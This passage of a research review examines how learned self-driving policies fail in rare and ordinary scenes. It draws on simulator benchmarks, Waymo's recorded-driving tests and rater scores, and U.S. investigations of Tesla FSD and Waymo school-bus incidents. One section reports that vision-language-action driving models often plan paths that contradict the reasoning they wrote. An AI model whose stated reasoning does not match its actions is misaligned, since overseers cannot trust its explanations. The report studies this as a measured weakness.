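Researchers can move or delete a single object in PlanT 2.0's input and see how its plan changes, which makes it easier to find out what the policy has learned. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) ran such tests in *PlanT 2.0*, before they built Fail2Drive. The policy was among the best available, with 84% success on Bench2Drive, a standard set of 220 short CARLA routes. It learned from demonstrations by PDM-Lite, the hand-written program that they extended for Fail2Drive.

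When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane or to the side of the road, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve as if the site were in its own lane. When they deleted the cones, it planned to drive straight through the warning sign. The training data contained so few kinds of obstacle that a fixed reaction to cones almost always worked.

PlanT 2.0 also learned habits from regularities in PDM-Lite's driving. PDM-Lite always changed lanes along much the same curve. When the researchers placed the car closer to an obstacle, PlanT 2.0 failed to plan a steeper curve, so its path ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite also began to overtake only when the oncoming lane was clear, so the researchers manually rotated the car while oncoming traffic was approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, PlanT 2.0's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. It behaved as if the car's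 rotation meant that the road was clear, which is a form of causal confusion.

In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car. The arrangement of parked cars was always the same, so PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before the other car moved. CARLA times the manoeuvre by the speed of the policy's car, so braking early delayed the manoeuvre. The two cars could then be closer together than in any demonstration. When the researchers reproduced this by moving the policy's car to within six metres of the other car, the policy planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

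PlanT 2.0 also often kept accelerating after a collision. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained only successful drives, with no examples of what to do just before or after a crash. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in SimLingo's training data, which contained few near-collisions even though SimLingo often got into them when it drove. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes on Bench2Drive. Further training that included these situations raised its success rate on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes from 55% to 63%. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a 76% success rate for a modified SimLingo on the familiar events of Bench2Drive.

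### Hand-written planners also fail in rare scenes

Failures in unfamiliar situations also have causes other than imitation. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tested learned and hand-written planners on a benchmark called interPlan. They modified real scenes from nuPlan, a dataset with its own closed-loop simulator, by adding construction zones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalkers, or by changing the route so that the car had to change lanes. The benchmark has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. All the planners received the positions of other road users directly, and the learned ones had trained only on unmodified nuPlan scenes.

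| Planner | Type | Common scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 77 | 31 |
| IDM + MOBIL | Hand-written | 75 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |

The hand-written planners did better on interPlan but still lost more than half of their scores. At accident sites, every planner except DTPP scored zero.

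The two types often failed in different ways. In the lane-change scenarios, IDM and PDM-Closed never collided, but they also never reached the required lane because they cannot change lanes. UrbanDriver and PDM-Open avoided collisions in fewer than half of these scenarios. The interPlan score is zero whether a car causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle, so it does not measure how dangerous a planner is.

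*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with a separate safety score. It includes more than 230 nuPlan scenarios in which language models control some of the people and vehicles around the car. In the scenarios where collisions are the main danger, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 0.77 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and a planner that combines learned and hand-written parts matched it. The purely learned planners scored between 0.30 and 0.66. Rule-based planners did not always do better than learned ones, since IDM, which also follows simple rules, scored 0.51.

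### Leading policies fail ordinary turns

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading policies can make a normal turn at a junction. They took 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. A policy failed a turn if the car left the road, caused a collision, stalled, missed the turn or never reached the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light did not count as a failure. The table gives the percentage of turns that each released model passed.

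| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The six models passed 36% of turns in Odyssey on average. In the open-loop NAVSIM benchmark, the four models with a score passed 86% to 95% of turns, even under a stricter rule. Nine out of ten failed turns in Odyssey involved no collision with another vehicle, so traffic was seldom the problem. The better models, garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR, passed at least 87% of straight stretches of similar length in Odyssey.

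To find the cause, Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions before each HUGSIM turn. The same model often passed from one start and failed from another, although the two approaches looked alike until the car entered the junction. The researchers then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to turns that three models had passed. When the rotation was in a model's weaker direction, it failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, depending on the model. In failed turns, the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2 degrees. The car then passed 36 of 71 turns, compared with three when they applied the same angle in a random direction.

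These results fit the theory of compounding errors. The models planned the turns well from the human driver's positions, but corrected too little once their own driving had put them a few degrees off. The demonstrations may include few cars at that angle even though the junction is ordinary, so whether this is a long-tail failure depends on whether "rare" describes the road or the car's position on it.

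If only 0.03% of turns on real roads involve something rare, the results are strong evidence against the idea that these models fail mainly in the tail. For a model that failed half of its ordinary turns and every rare one, the rare turns would make up only about 0.06% of its failures. Gao and colleagues also cite NavSafe-∞, a test in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of safety-critical events. That is close to the best result here on ordinary turns, 68%, although the tests used different scenes and rules.

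The pass rates probably understate what the models can do. Models did best in simulators that their developers had used for training or testing, so unfamiliar inputs or settings are part of the problem. On Odyssey, each model failed between 16% and 40% of its turns because the car never reached the junction, usually after an earlier mistake had ended the drive. The pass rates also depend on the software that converts plans into steering. When Gao and colleagues replaced it in one Odyssey test, their own policy passed half as many turns. However, they found that neither late turn commands nor flaws in the simulated images explained the failures.

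### What simulation cannot show

Simulator tests can't measure how often a situation occurs on the road. Fail2Drive's designers chose to include as many unfamiliar routes as ordinary ones, so it can provide a failure ratio for its own scenes but not a failure share or a harm share for real driving. The average fall of 22.8% could also have been much larger or smaller with a different selection of scenes. Some of the scenes target weaknesses the designers already knew about, such as PlanT 2.0's dependence on cones.

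The demonstrations in CARLA also differ from real driving, because policies trained there usually copy a program, either the hand-written PDM-Lite or Think2Drive, which learned by reinforcement learning. Human drivers vary more, and a large record of real driving should contain at least some people waiting at blocked roads. The habits found in PlanT 2.0 may therefore be stronger than those of a policy trained on human driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that some of these habits may be specific to CARLA or its expert. They also limit Fail2Drive's claims to simulation, and argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads but does not guarantee it.

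Low scores can also come from faults in the simulator. Before building interPlan, Hallgarten and colleagues looked for difficult scenes in an ordinary nuPlan test set by picking out those in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%. They found 51. In 20 of these, the simulator had started the car in an impossible position or made an object appear suddenly in front of it. In another eight, simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light. In 13 more, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other ten were collisions, six with pedestrians who could not react to the car and four with merging vehicles that did not react to it.

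## Tests on recorded real driving

A large sample of recorded traffic contains rare scenes about as often as drivers meet them, so unlike staged tests such as Fail2Drive, it can be used to estimate the failure share. Researchers at Waymo published the figures needed for this estimate in 2022. Most newer tests on recordings use only rare scenes and judge the policy's planned paths without letting it drive.

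### Failure rates in the hardest segments

For *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), the Waymo team cut more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco into 10-second segments and set aside 6.4 million of them for training. The policies were object-based planners that also took the road layout and traffic lights as input.

To rank segments by difficulty, the team trained a separate model to predict whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment in simulation. This model learned from about 5,600 segments that people had marked as ending badly and 80,000 marked as safe. Each policy then drove the test segments in closed loop, and failed a segment if the car touched another object or left the drivable area.

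The next table gives the results for behaviour cloning trained on all the data. The last column is each group's fraction of segments times its failure rate, divided by the overall failure rate. For the hardest 1%, this is 0.01 × 9.74 / 4.35.

| Test segments | Failure rate | Approximate share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 1% | 9.74% | 2.2% |
| Hardest 10% | 6.72% | 15% |
| Hardest 50% | 5.14% | 59% |
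| All | 4.35% | 100% |

The policy failed 2.3 times as often in the hardest 1% of segments as in the other 99%, but about 98% of its failures happened in the easier segments. The failure rate in the hardest 1% would have to be 99 times as high as in the rest for half of the failures to fall there. This policy failed about 4.3% of the easier segments, so even if it had failed every one of the hardest, they would have made up only 19% of its failures.

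A failure rate of 4.35% per 10-second segment means a failure about every four minutes. The tested policy is therefore far too weak to put on a road, and a much better policy could have a larger share of its failures in the long tail.

The 2% figure is also approximate, because the difficulty groups came from a different period of driving than the full test set. In ten of the paper's twelve combinations of method and training data, the failure rate is higher on all segments than on the hardest half. If both sets represented the same driving, policies would have to fail more often on the easier half than on the harder half. That could be true of policies trained only on hard segments, but two policies trained on everything show the same pattern. Still, if the true ratio were 99, the mismatch between test sets would be unlikely to lower the measured ratio to 2.3.

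The test also replays other road users' recorded movements, so a car that slows down more than the human driver did may be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have braked in reality. It counts every failure equally, whether a scraped door or a head-on crash. If each failure in the hardest 1% did 100 times as much harm (the illustrative value used at the start) as a failure elsewhere, those failures would account for about 70% of the harm. The hardest 1% is also a broad group, about 30 times as large as Waymo's 0.03% of rare scenes, and the team used predicted difficulty only as a stand-in for rarity.

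### Adding a penalty for collisions

Behaviour cloning's training objective has no term for collisions, so the team compared it with methods that train while the policy drives in simulation. MGAIL also uses only imitation, but it trains the policy to reach the same situations as the human driver as well as choose the same actions. SAC is reinforcement learning without imitation. BC-SAC combines behaviour cloning with SAC and a simple reward that penalises the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, with a larger penalty the closer it gets.

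All methods did best overall when they trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which gave these results:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments, BC-SAC covered less of the route and failed slightly more often, although the difference in failure rate is within the variation between training runs. The penalty thus reduced failures where they were most frequent but did not measurably reduce the total.

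The replayed traffic may have hidden part of BC-SAC's gain. The team sorted 40 failures of each method by type. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Real drivers would probably have avoided some of these collisions. MGAIL had 16 small sideways scrapes and BC-SAC had 8. The team suspects that pure imitation is insensitive to scrapes because a path that just touches another car is almost the same as one that just misses it.

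### A good score from the car's own speed

Closed-loop tests on recordings are still less common than open-loop ones. For several years, many researchers tested end-to-end planners in open loop on nuScenes, a public dataset built mainly for perception. Xu and colleagues at Waymo note that some studies got strong results on it by extrapolating the car's past motion, without using the camera images.

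This works because cars usually keep doing what they are doing. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) put straight driving and regular turns at about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a planner predicts that it will hold that speed and be 30 metres ahead after three seconds. If the driver eases off by 0.2 metres per second squared, the planner is wrong by only 0.9 metres. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a pedestrian, the car stops after about 6 metres and the planner is wrong by 24 metres. But if such braking occurs once in 10,000 test moments, it adds 2.4 millimetres to the average error.

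A planner that ignores the road can therefore score well until it has to respond to something on it. This shortcut is a version of the copycat problem in which the planner relies on past motion instead of past actions, and some developers now withhold that information. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) left out the car's past path because it can reveal so much of the future path. Their network still received the current speed and acceleration, though, and once a car has begun to brake, its acceleration alone reveals a good deal about what it will do next.

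### How people rate a planned path

WOD-E2E, the dataset Waymo built from its search for rare scenes, scores driving by human ratings instead of distance from a single recorded path. Labellers choose the critical moment in each scene and rate three possible paths for the next five seconds. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must be safe and feasible, with a score of 6 or more.

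A planner's path receives the rating r of the nearest rated path if it stays within a limit τ of it. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or faster, the limit after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. After five seconds, it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At a distance d beyond the limit, the score shrinks quickly:

score = r × 0.1^(d/τ − 1), but at least 4

In one scene, a cyclist approaches from the left, and the paths rated 10 continue straight ahead at moderate speed. A model planned to go much more slowly and lost points. Suppose its path put the car 5 metres behind the best path after three seconds and 9 metres behind after five. Each distance is 1.25 times the limit for that time, so the score would be 10 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.6.

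The average score is a poor guide to danger because no plan can score below 4. A plan far from every rated path gets 4 whether it would stop needlessly or run someone over. A planner that scored 9 in 82% of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8.1, about the same as the best planners today.

The test may also show planners part of the correct response. Labellers choose a moment when the recorded car has already started to react, because its earlier motion would otherwise bias a planner towards not reacting. The motion history given to planners can therefore include the start of the braking or swerving, which a planner could just continue.

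### Standings in 2026

Waymo holds no formal competition in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* page confirms that the leaderboards remain open. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, listed the best published scores on the hidden test set in October. These are the top of their list and their own result:

| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted by Seo and Joa | 8.135 |
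| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 |
| NTR, several models combined | 8.046 |
| RAP | 8.043 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| SUV | 7.94 |

The ten best earlier methods score within a quarter of a point of each other. Poutine led the 2025 competition, and the best score has risen by only 0.15 since. *NativeDrive* (November 2026) reports a score of 7.86, the highest among the methods it lists that don't use reinforcement learning.

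Scores may be levelling off because this measure leaves little room for improvement. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) found in *Poutine* that the paths recorded in the validation scenes scored only 8.13, while their imitation-trained base model scored 8.12. The model nearly matched expert driving in rare scenes by this measure, but that does not show it drove as safely, because the score only compares short paths starting from moments the recorded car had reached.

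Average scores also hide differences among the rare scenes. The "Spotlight" group contains scenes chosen for their unusual objects, and planners do worse there. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.06 overall for its smaller model but 7.25 on this group. For four other planners in the same comparison, the gap ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 points. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) reports that its planner scored lower on the test set than on the validation set. It attributes this to the test set having more scenes that require urgent stopping or giving way, which the navigation commands "left", "right" and "straight" cannot express. Stopping was also a weakness in Fail2Drive.

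### Distance from the path and danger

The human ratings let researchers check how well the usual open-loop measure, average displacement error, works in rare scenes. This error is the mean distance between a planned path and a reference path. Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found that planners with smaller errors had only slightly better ratings. WayNet had one of the smallest errors, 2.8 metres, but a lower rating than most, while HMVLM had a larger error than many planners and a rating near the top. The paper describes the reference as the recorded path, but under the rules on Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page, the reference is the best-rated path. If the submissions were scored by those rules, even staying close to the best-rated path did not guarantee a good rating.

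In a further test, Xu and colleagues made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other traffic reacted to it. The path that people rated highest was also the best on measures of collisions, progress and staying on the road in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest displacement error. This supports the raters' judgement, but every path in the test had already been rated, so the test does not show how well the score works for a planner's path that falls between the rated ones.

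In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected 151 validation scenes, leaving out those where the expert kept a constant speed. They showed annotators the expert's path next to a planner's, and the annotators judged whether the planner's departure from the expert's path added a threat. The team then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's official driver handbook.

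| Planner | Average displacement error | Paths with an added threat | Paths with a collision-type threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (the team's own version) | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA (the team's own planner) | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner closest to the reference path added threats most often. Within a single planner's results, larger errors tended to go with more threats, but Sun and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they compared planners. The direction of an error matters as well as its size, since an error of one metre towards a parked car is worse than the same error away from it. The rater feedback score was no better an indicator of added threats, as 40% of the top-scoring tenth of paths still added one.

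Annotators had instructions to mark any plausible future risk, and much of the total is what the team calls low-quality driving, so these percentages do not mean that planners would crash in half of all rare scenes. The three researchers who labelled the scenes mostly agreed with each other, but other annotators were less consistent. The expert has a perfect record by definition, because every path is judged against the expert's own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a large gap separates planners from human drivers, but measuring it would require running a second human driver's path through the same test.

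The study also suggests that different planners find many of the same scenes hard. Of the scenes where either Poutine or RAP added threats, both did so in 73%. But each planner added threats in more than half the dataset, so chance alone would give about 40%. Of the scenes in the worst tenth by displacement error for either planner, 56% were in the worst tenth for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

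### When the plan departs from the stated reason

Vision-language-action models often describe a maneuver in text before planning a path. Wagner and colleagues used these descriptions to study decisions in rare situations. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. It appeared in March 2026, and the team has since added newer models.

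One model wrote that it would slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of its lane was closed ahead, but it planned a path that went straight at the same speed. To count such mismatches, researchers used a small language model to extract the steering and acceleration actions from the text, then compared them with the planned path. Across ten models, the path included every stated action in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model.

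NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had the best paths of the ten models, but its path matched every action stated in its reasoning in only 14% of scenes. This strict count overstates the mismatch, because a single departure fails the whole scene. On average, Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its stated actions. If four actions each had an independent 56% chance of appearing in the path, all four would appear in about 10% of scenes.

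When the written actions and the planned path disagreed, turning the actions into a path with a simple model of the car's movement usually gave a better plan than the network's own. This suggests that some models have the information to choose the right action in a rare scene but fail to use it when planning the path. ReactBench-AD similarly found models that wrote that they should stop but planned to brake too weakly.

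Written reasoning can also mislead. Seo and Joa cite earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene, so text that is better than the planned path may still often be wrong. Seo and Joa also varied how strongly the reasoning influenced Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. The unmodified model passed 252 of 300 scenes, compared with 243 without the reasoning and 262 when a small controller adjusted the reasoning's influence. Each version drove each scene only once, so chance may explain part of these differences. Wagner and colleagues also found that corrupting the text into nonsense had only a weak effect on the plans, while removing it helped some models and harmed others.

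Neither comparison shows that the mismatch is specific to rare situations. Wagner and colleagues chose rare scenes because ordinary driving offers little to reason about, and almost any simple path agrees with a plan to keep going.

### Does more data help rare cases as fast as common ones?

A larger fleet would eventually solve the problem if rare situations only needed more examples and performance in them kept improving. Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the same kind of camera-based network on different amounts of driving data, from 16 to 8,192 hours, collected in more than ten countries. For each of three manoeuvres, they measured how far the network's planned position after three seconds was from the human driver's. The last two columns of the table are derived from the curves and errors they report for their smaller network.

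| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 8,192 hours | Fall in error from 16 to 8,192 hours | Fall from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 42% | 2.5% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 41% | 3.5% |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.54 m | 30% | 2.5% |

Lane changes, the rarest of the three, improved least over the whole range of dataset sizes. But turns improved almost as much as lane keeping with less than a sixteenth as much data, and in the last doubling both rarer manoeuvres improved at least as much as lane keeping. The difficulty of a manoeuvre probably matters as well as its frequency. If the test data have the same mix of manoeuvres as the training data, lane keeping still accounts for about 85% of the total error, even though the error on each turn or lane change is roughly twice as large.

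A larger network helped the rarer manoeuvres most. It matched the smaller network's final error on lane changes with 78% less data, on turns with 68% less and on lane keeping with 64% less. An apparent shortage of rare examples may therefore be partly due to a network too small to use them well.

Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the smaller network's overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of ordinary driving data, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. In closed-loop tests on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the average distance between failures stopped improving much earlier, at 256 hours of training data, and stayed at about a kilometre. The team attributes this partly to situations that the policy's own driving creates and that the recordings do not contain.

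*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found steadier gains. Waymo researchers trained 84 object-based models with up to 118 million parameters, increasing model size and data together. As they used more computation for training, both the open-loop error and the number of closed-loop failures kept falling. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement. For example, Waymo's planners did not have to interpret simulated camera images, and its simulator included other vehicles that could react.

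Waymo's test scenes were chosen to be interesting and varied, so the results are encouraging for unusual situations. However, a policy failed a scene if it collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures could therefore fall because the policy matched human speeds better, with no change in collisions. The results for the three manoeuvres in the NVIDIA study are also inconclusive about emergencies, because even lane changes are about 100 times as common as Waymo's rare scenes.

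The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios works better than adding randomly chosen ones. Similarly, in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, behaviour cloning trained on 400,000 segments from the hardest 10% failed 5.79% of the time on the hardest 1%, compared with 9.74% when it trained on 6.4 million unselected segments. It also failed less often over all segments. But training on only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, raised the overall failure rate to 6.85%.

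Training on ordinary driving can still improve a policy's performance on rare scenes considerably. Rowe and colleagues started with a general vision-language model that scored 5.59 on WOD-E2E's validation scenes. After training on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left, it scored 7.74 on Waymo's rare American scenes without having seen any Waymo data. Training instead on 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes gave 7.95, and using both gave 8.12. Much of the first gain may have come from learning to produce a sensible path at all. The Waymo data may also have helped more partly because its cameras and roads matched those in the validation scenes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

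## Cars on public roads: crash reports, investigations and recalls

Tesla and Waymo have put learned driving software on American roads, and federal agencies have published documents about some of its failures. Unlike benchmarks, these documents cover real injuries and deaths. But they are weaker evidence about imitation learning, because neither company is known to rely on behaviour cloning alone and neither has fully explained how it trains its software.

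### How far these systems learn by imitation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches the road and remains responsible. In its early 2024 release notes for version 12, Tesla said that a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Training on driving clips suggests imitation, but Tesla did not specify in the notes how it chose the clips, what loss it used or whether it added reinforcement learning. Tesla has also asked NHTSA to keep its detailed explanations of FSD confidential, arguing that releasing them would help competitors.

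Waymo, which runs robotaxis without human drivers, has published research on imitation, including the 2022 study in which a penalty for collisions reduced failures in the hardest segments. The policies in that research are not the software in its cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns school buses, Waymo describes a layered system. One part predicts what other road users intend to do, and engineered features are designed to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo does not explain in the filing how it trained any of these parts.

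The systems in the following cases use a lot of machine learning, but attributing their failures to imitation would take more evidence. One rough check is whether a human demonstrator would clearly have acted differently. If so, the car did not do what good demonstrations would have taught it, though the check does not show why. Otherwise, even a perfect copy of human driving might have failed in the same way.

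### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It covers about 2.9 million cars. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency had 58 incidents on file, of which 14 were crashes. Ten incidents caused injuries, 23 in all. Most of the reports fall into three groups:

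| Alleged violation | Owners' complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light, or failing to stop properly or read the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one violation, so the rows overlap.

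Red lights and lane markings are a routine part of driving, and a large driving record must contain millions of examples of people waiting at red lights, so a general shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely before driving into the intersection. A policy could do that if it had learned to rely on a cue that usually accompanies a green light, such as the car in the next lane pulling away. This is a guess, since NHTSA has not published a cause.

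Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This suggests that something about the intersection, perhaps the position of its signals, repeatedly caused the system to fail. Whether such failures count as routine or rare depends on how those terms are defined.

By December 2025 the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In the same letter, the agency asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD engaged, a number needed to calculate a rate. The 80 reports would amount to one per 12.5 million miles if drivers had used FSD for a billion miles, or one per 125 million if they had used it for ten billion. Either rate would exclude unreported violations.

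In a newer case, NHTSA began in October 2026 to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA has counted four reports and no crashes. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, imitation itself may be the cause, because people speed too, and a policy that copied them faithfully would learn to speed in an ordinary situation.

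### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other large Tesla investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. It began in October 2024 with four crashes. In March 2026, with nine crashes on file, one of which killed a pedestrian, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that this is often the last step before a recall and that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars.

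NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency learned of further crashes from Tesla's answers, and in these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

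These crashes are hard to attribute to imitation, for two reasons. First, the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla released version 12 to customers, so the car was probably running older software with much more hand-written code. Second, the sensors may be the cause. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. If glare hides the vehicle ahead from every camera, no policy can respond to it, however it was trained. Investigators are pursuing this possibility. In July 2026 they asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). They also asked for mileage in each driving mode, so almost two years into the investigation they still lacked the data needed to calculate crash rates.

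Low sun blinds people as well, so a human driver would not always have avoided these crashes. But most people notice when they cannot see, and they slow down. Recordings of human driving should contain many examples of this. The failure to recognise the bad conditions is a clearer departure from human behaviour than the failure to see the vehicle. These conditions are not especially rare, and in its July letter NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common during vehicle operation".

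### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped across a lawn in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office he had been using the car's automated driving technology. NHTSA opened a special investigation three days later. Early coverage described a Tesla "using an automated driving feature", though ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) added that the technology's role, if any, was unclear.

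Within four weeks of the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the system. Press accounts disagree on which system it was. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* names Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance product, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, names FSD.

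Anyone who listed this crash as a long-tail failure in June would have had to remove it in July. The same caution applies to the 46 special investigations that NHTSA has opened over the past decade into crashes of Teslas using self-driving or driver-assistance technology, according to ABC News. NHTSA opens these investigations when it suspects the technology may have played a part, before determining whether it did.

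Counting rules can also mix the two kinds of crash. For its low-visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. This rule stops a company from excluding crashes in which the system hands over control at the last moment, but the rule would also include crashes that a driver caused after taking over.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

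In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

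Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. According to its recall report, a car could stop correctly for a bus, then determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and start moving again. The feature that keeps cars from obstructing buses had existed for some time without causing this. The problem began when a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

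By that account, a designed priority and a new prediction method combined to produce the wrong action, which can be explained without a shortage of demonstrations or a misleading cue. The outcome still resembles what TransFuser++ did at the blocked road in Fail2Drive, where the car also detected the obstacle and then made the wrong decision about it.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 14 million miles in that time, which gives one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The failure rate per stopped school bus would be more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how often the cars met one. If they met one every 5,000 miles, they had about 2,800 encounters and were cited in 0.4% of them, whereas one every 50,000 miles would put the rate at 4%. The true failure rate was higher than the citation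 rate, because the first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour did not lead to a citation.

It seems obvious from the law that a human driver would have acted differently. In one incident, according to Austin's school district, quoted by GovTech, a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road, then drove through an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 was quite different. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the following preliminary account:

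1. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, another car passed.
4. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

Five human drivers broke the law in this incident. The Waymo acted correctly until another person gave it the wrong answer. Recordings of that street that morning would have made poor demonstrations, because a policy that copied the surrounding drivers would have passed the bus sooner than the Waymo did. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally.

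### Did the school-bus fix work?

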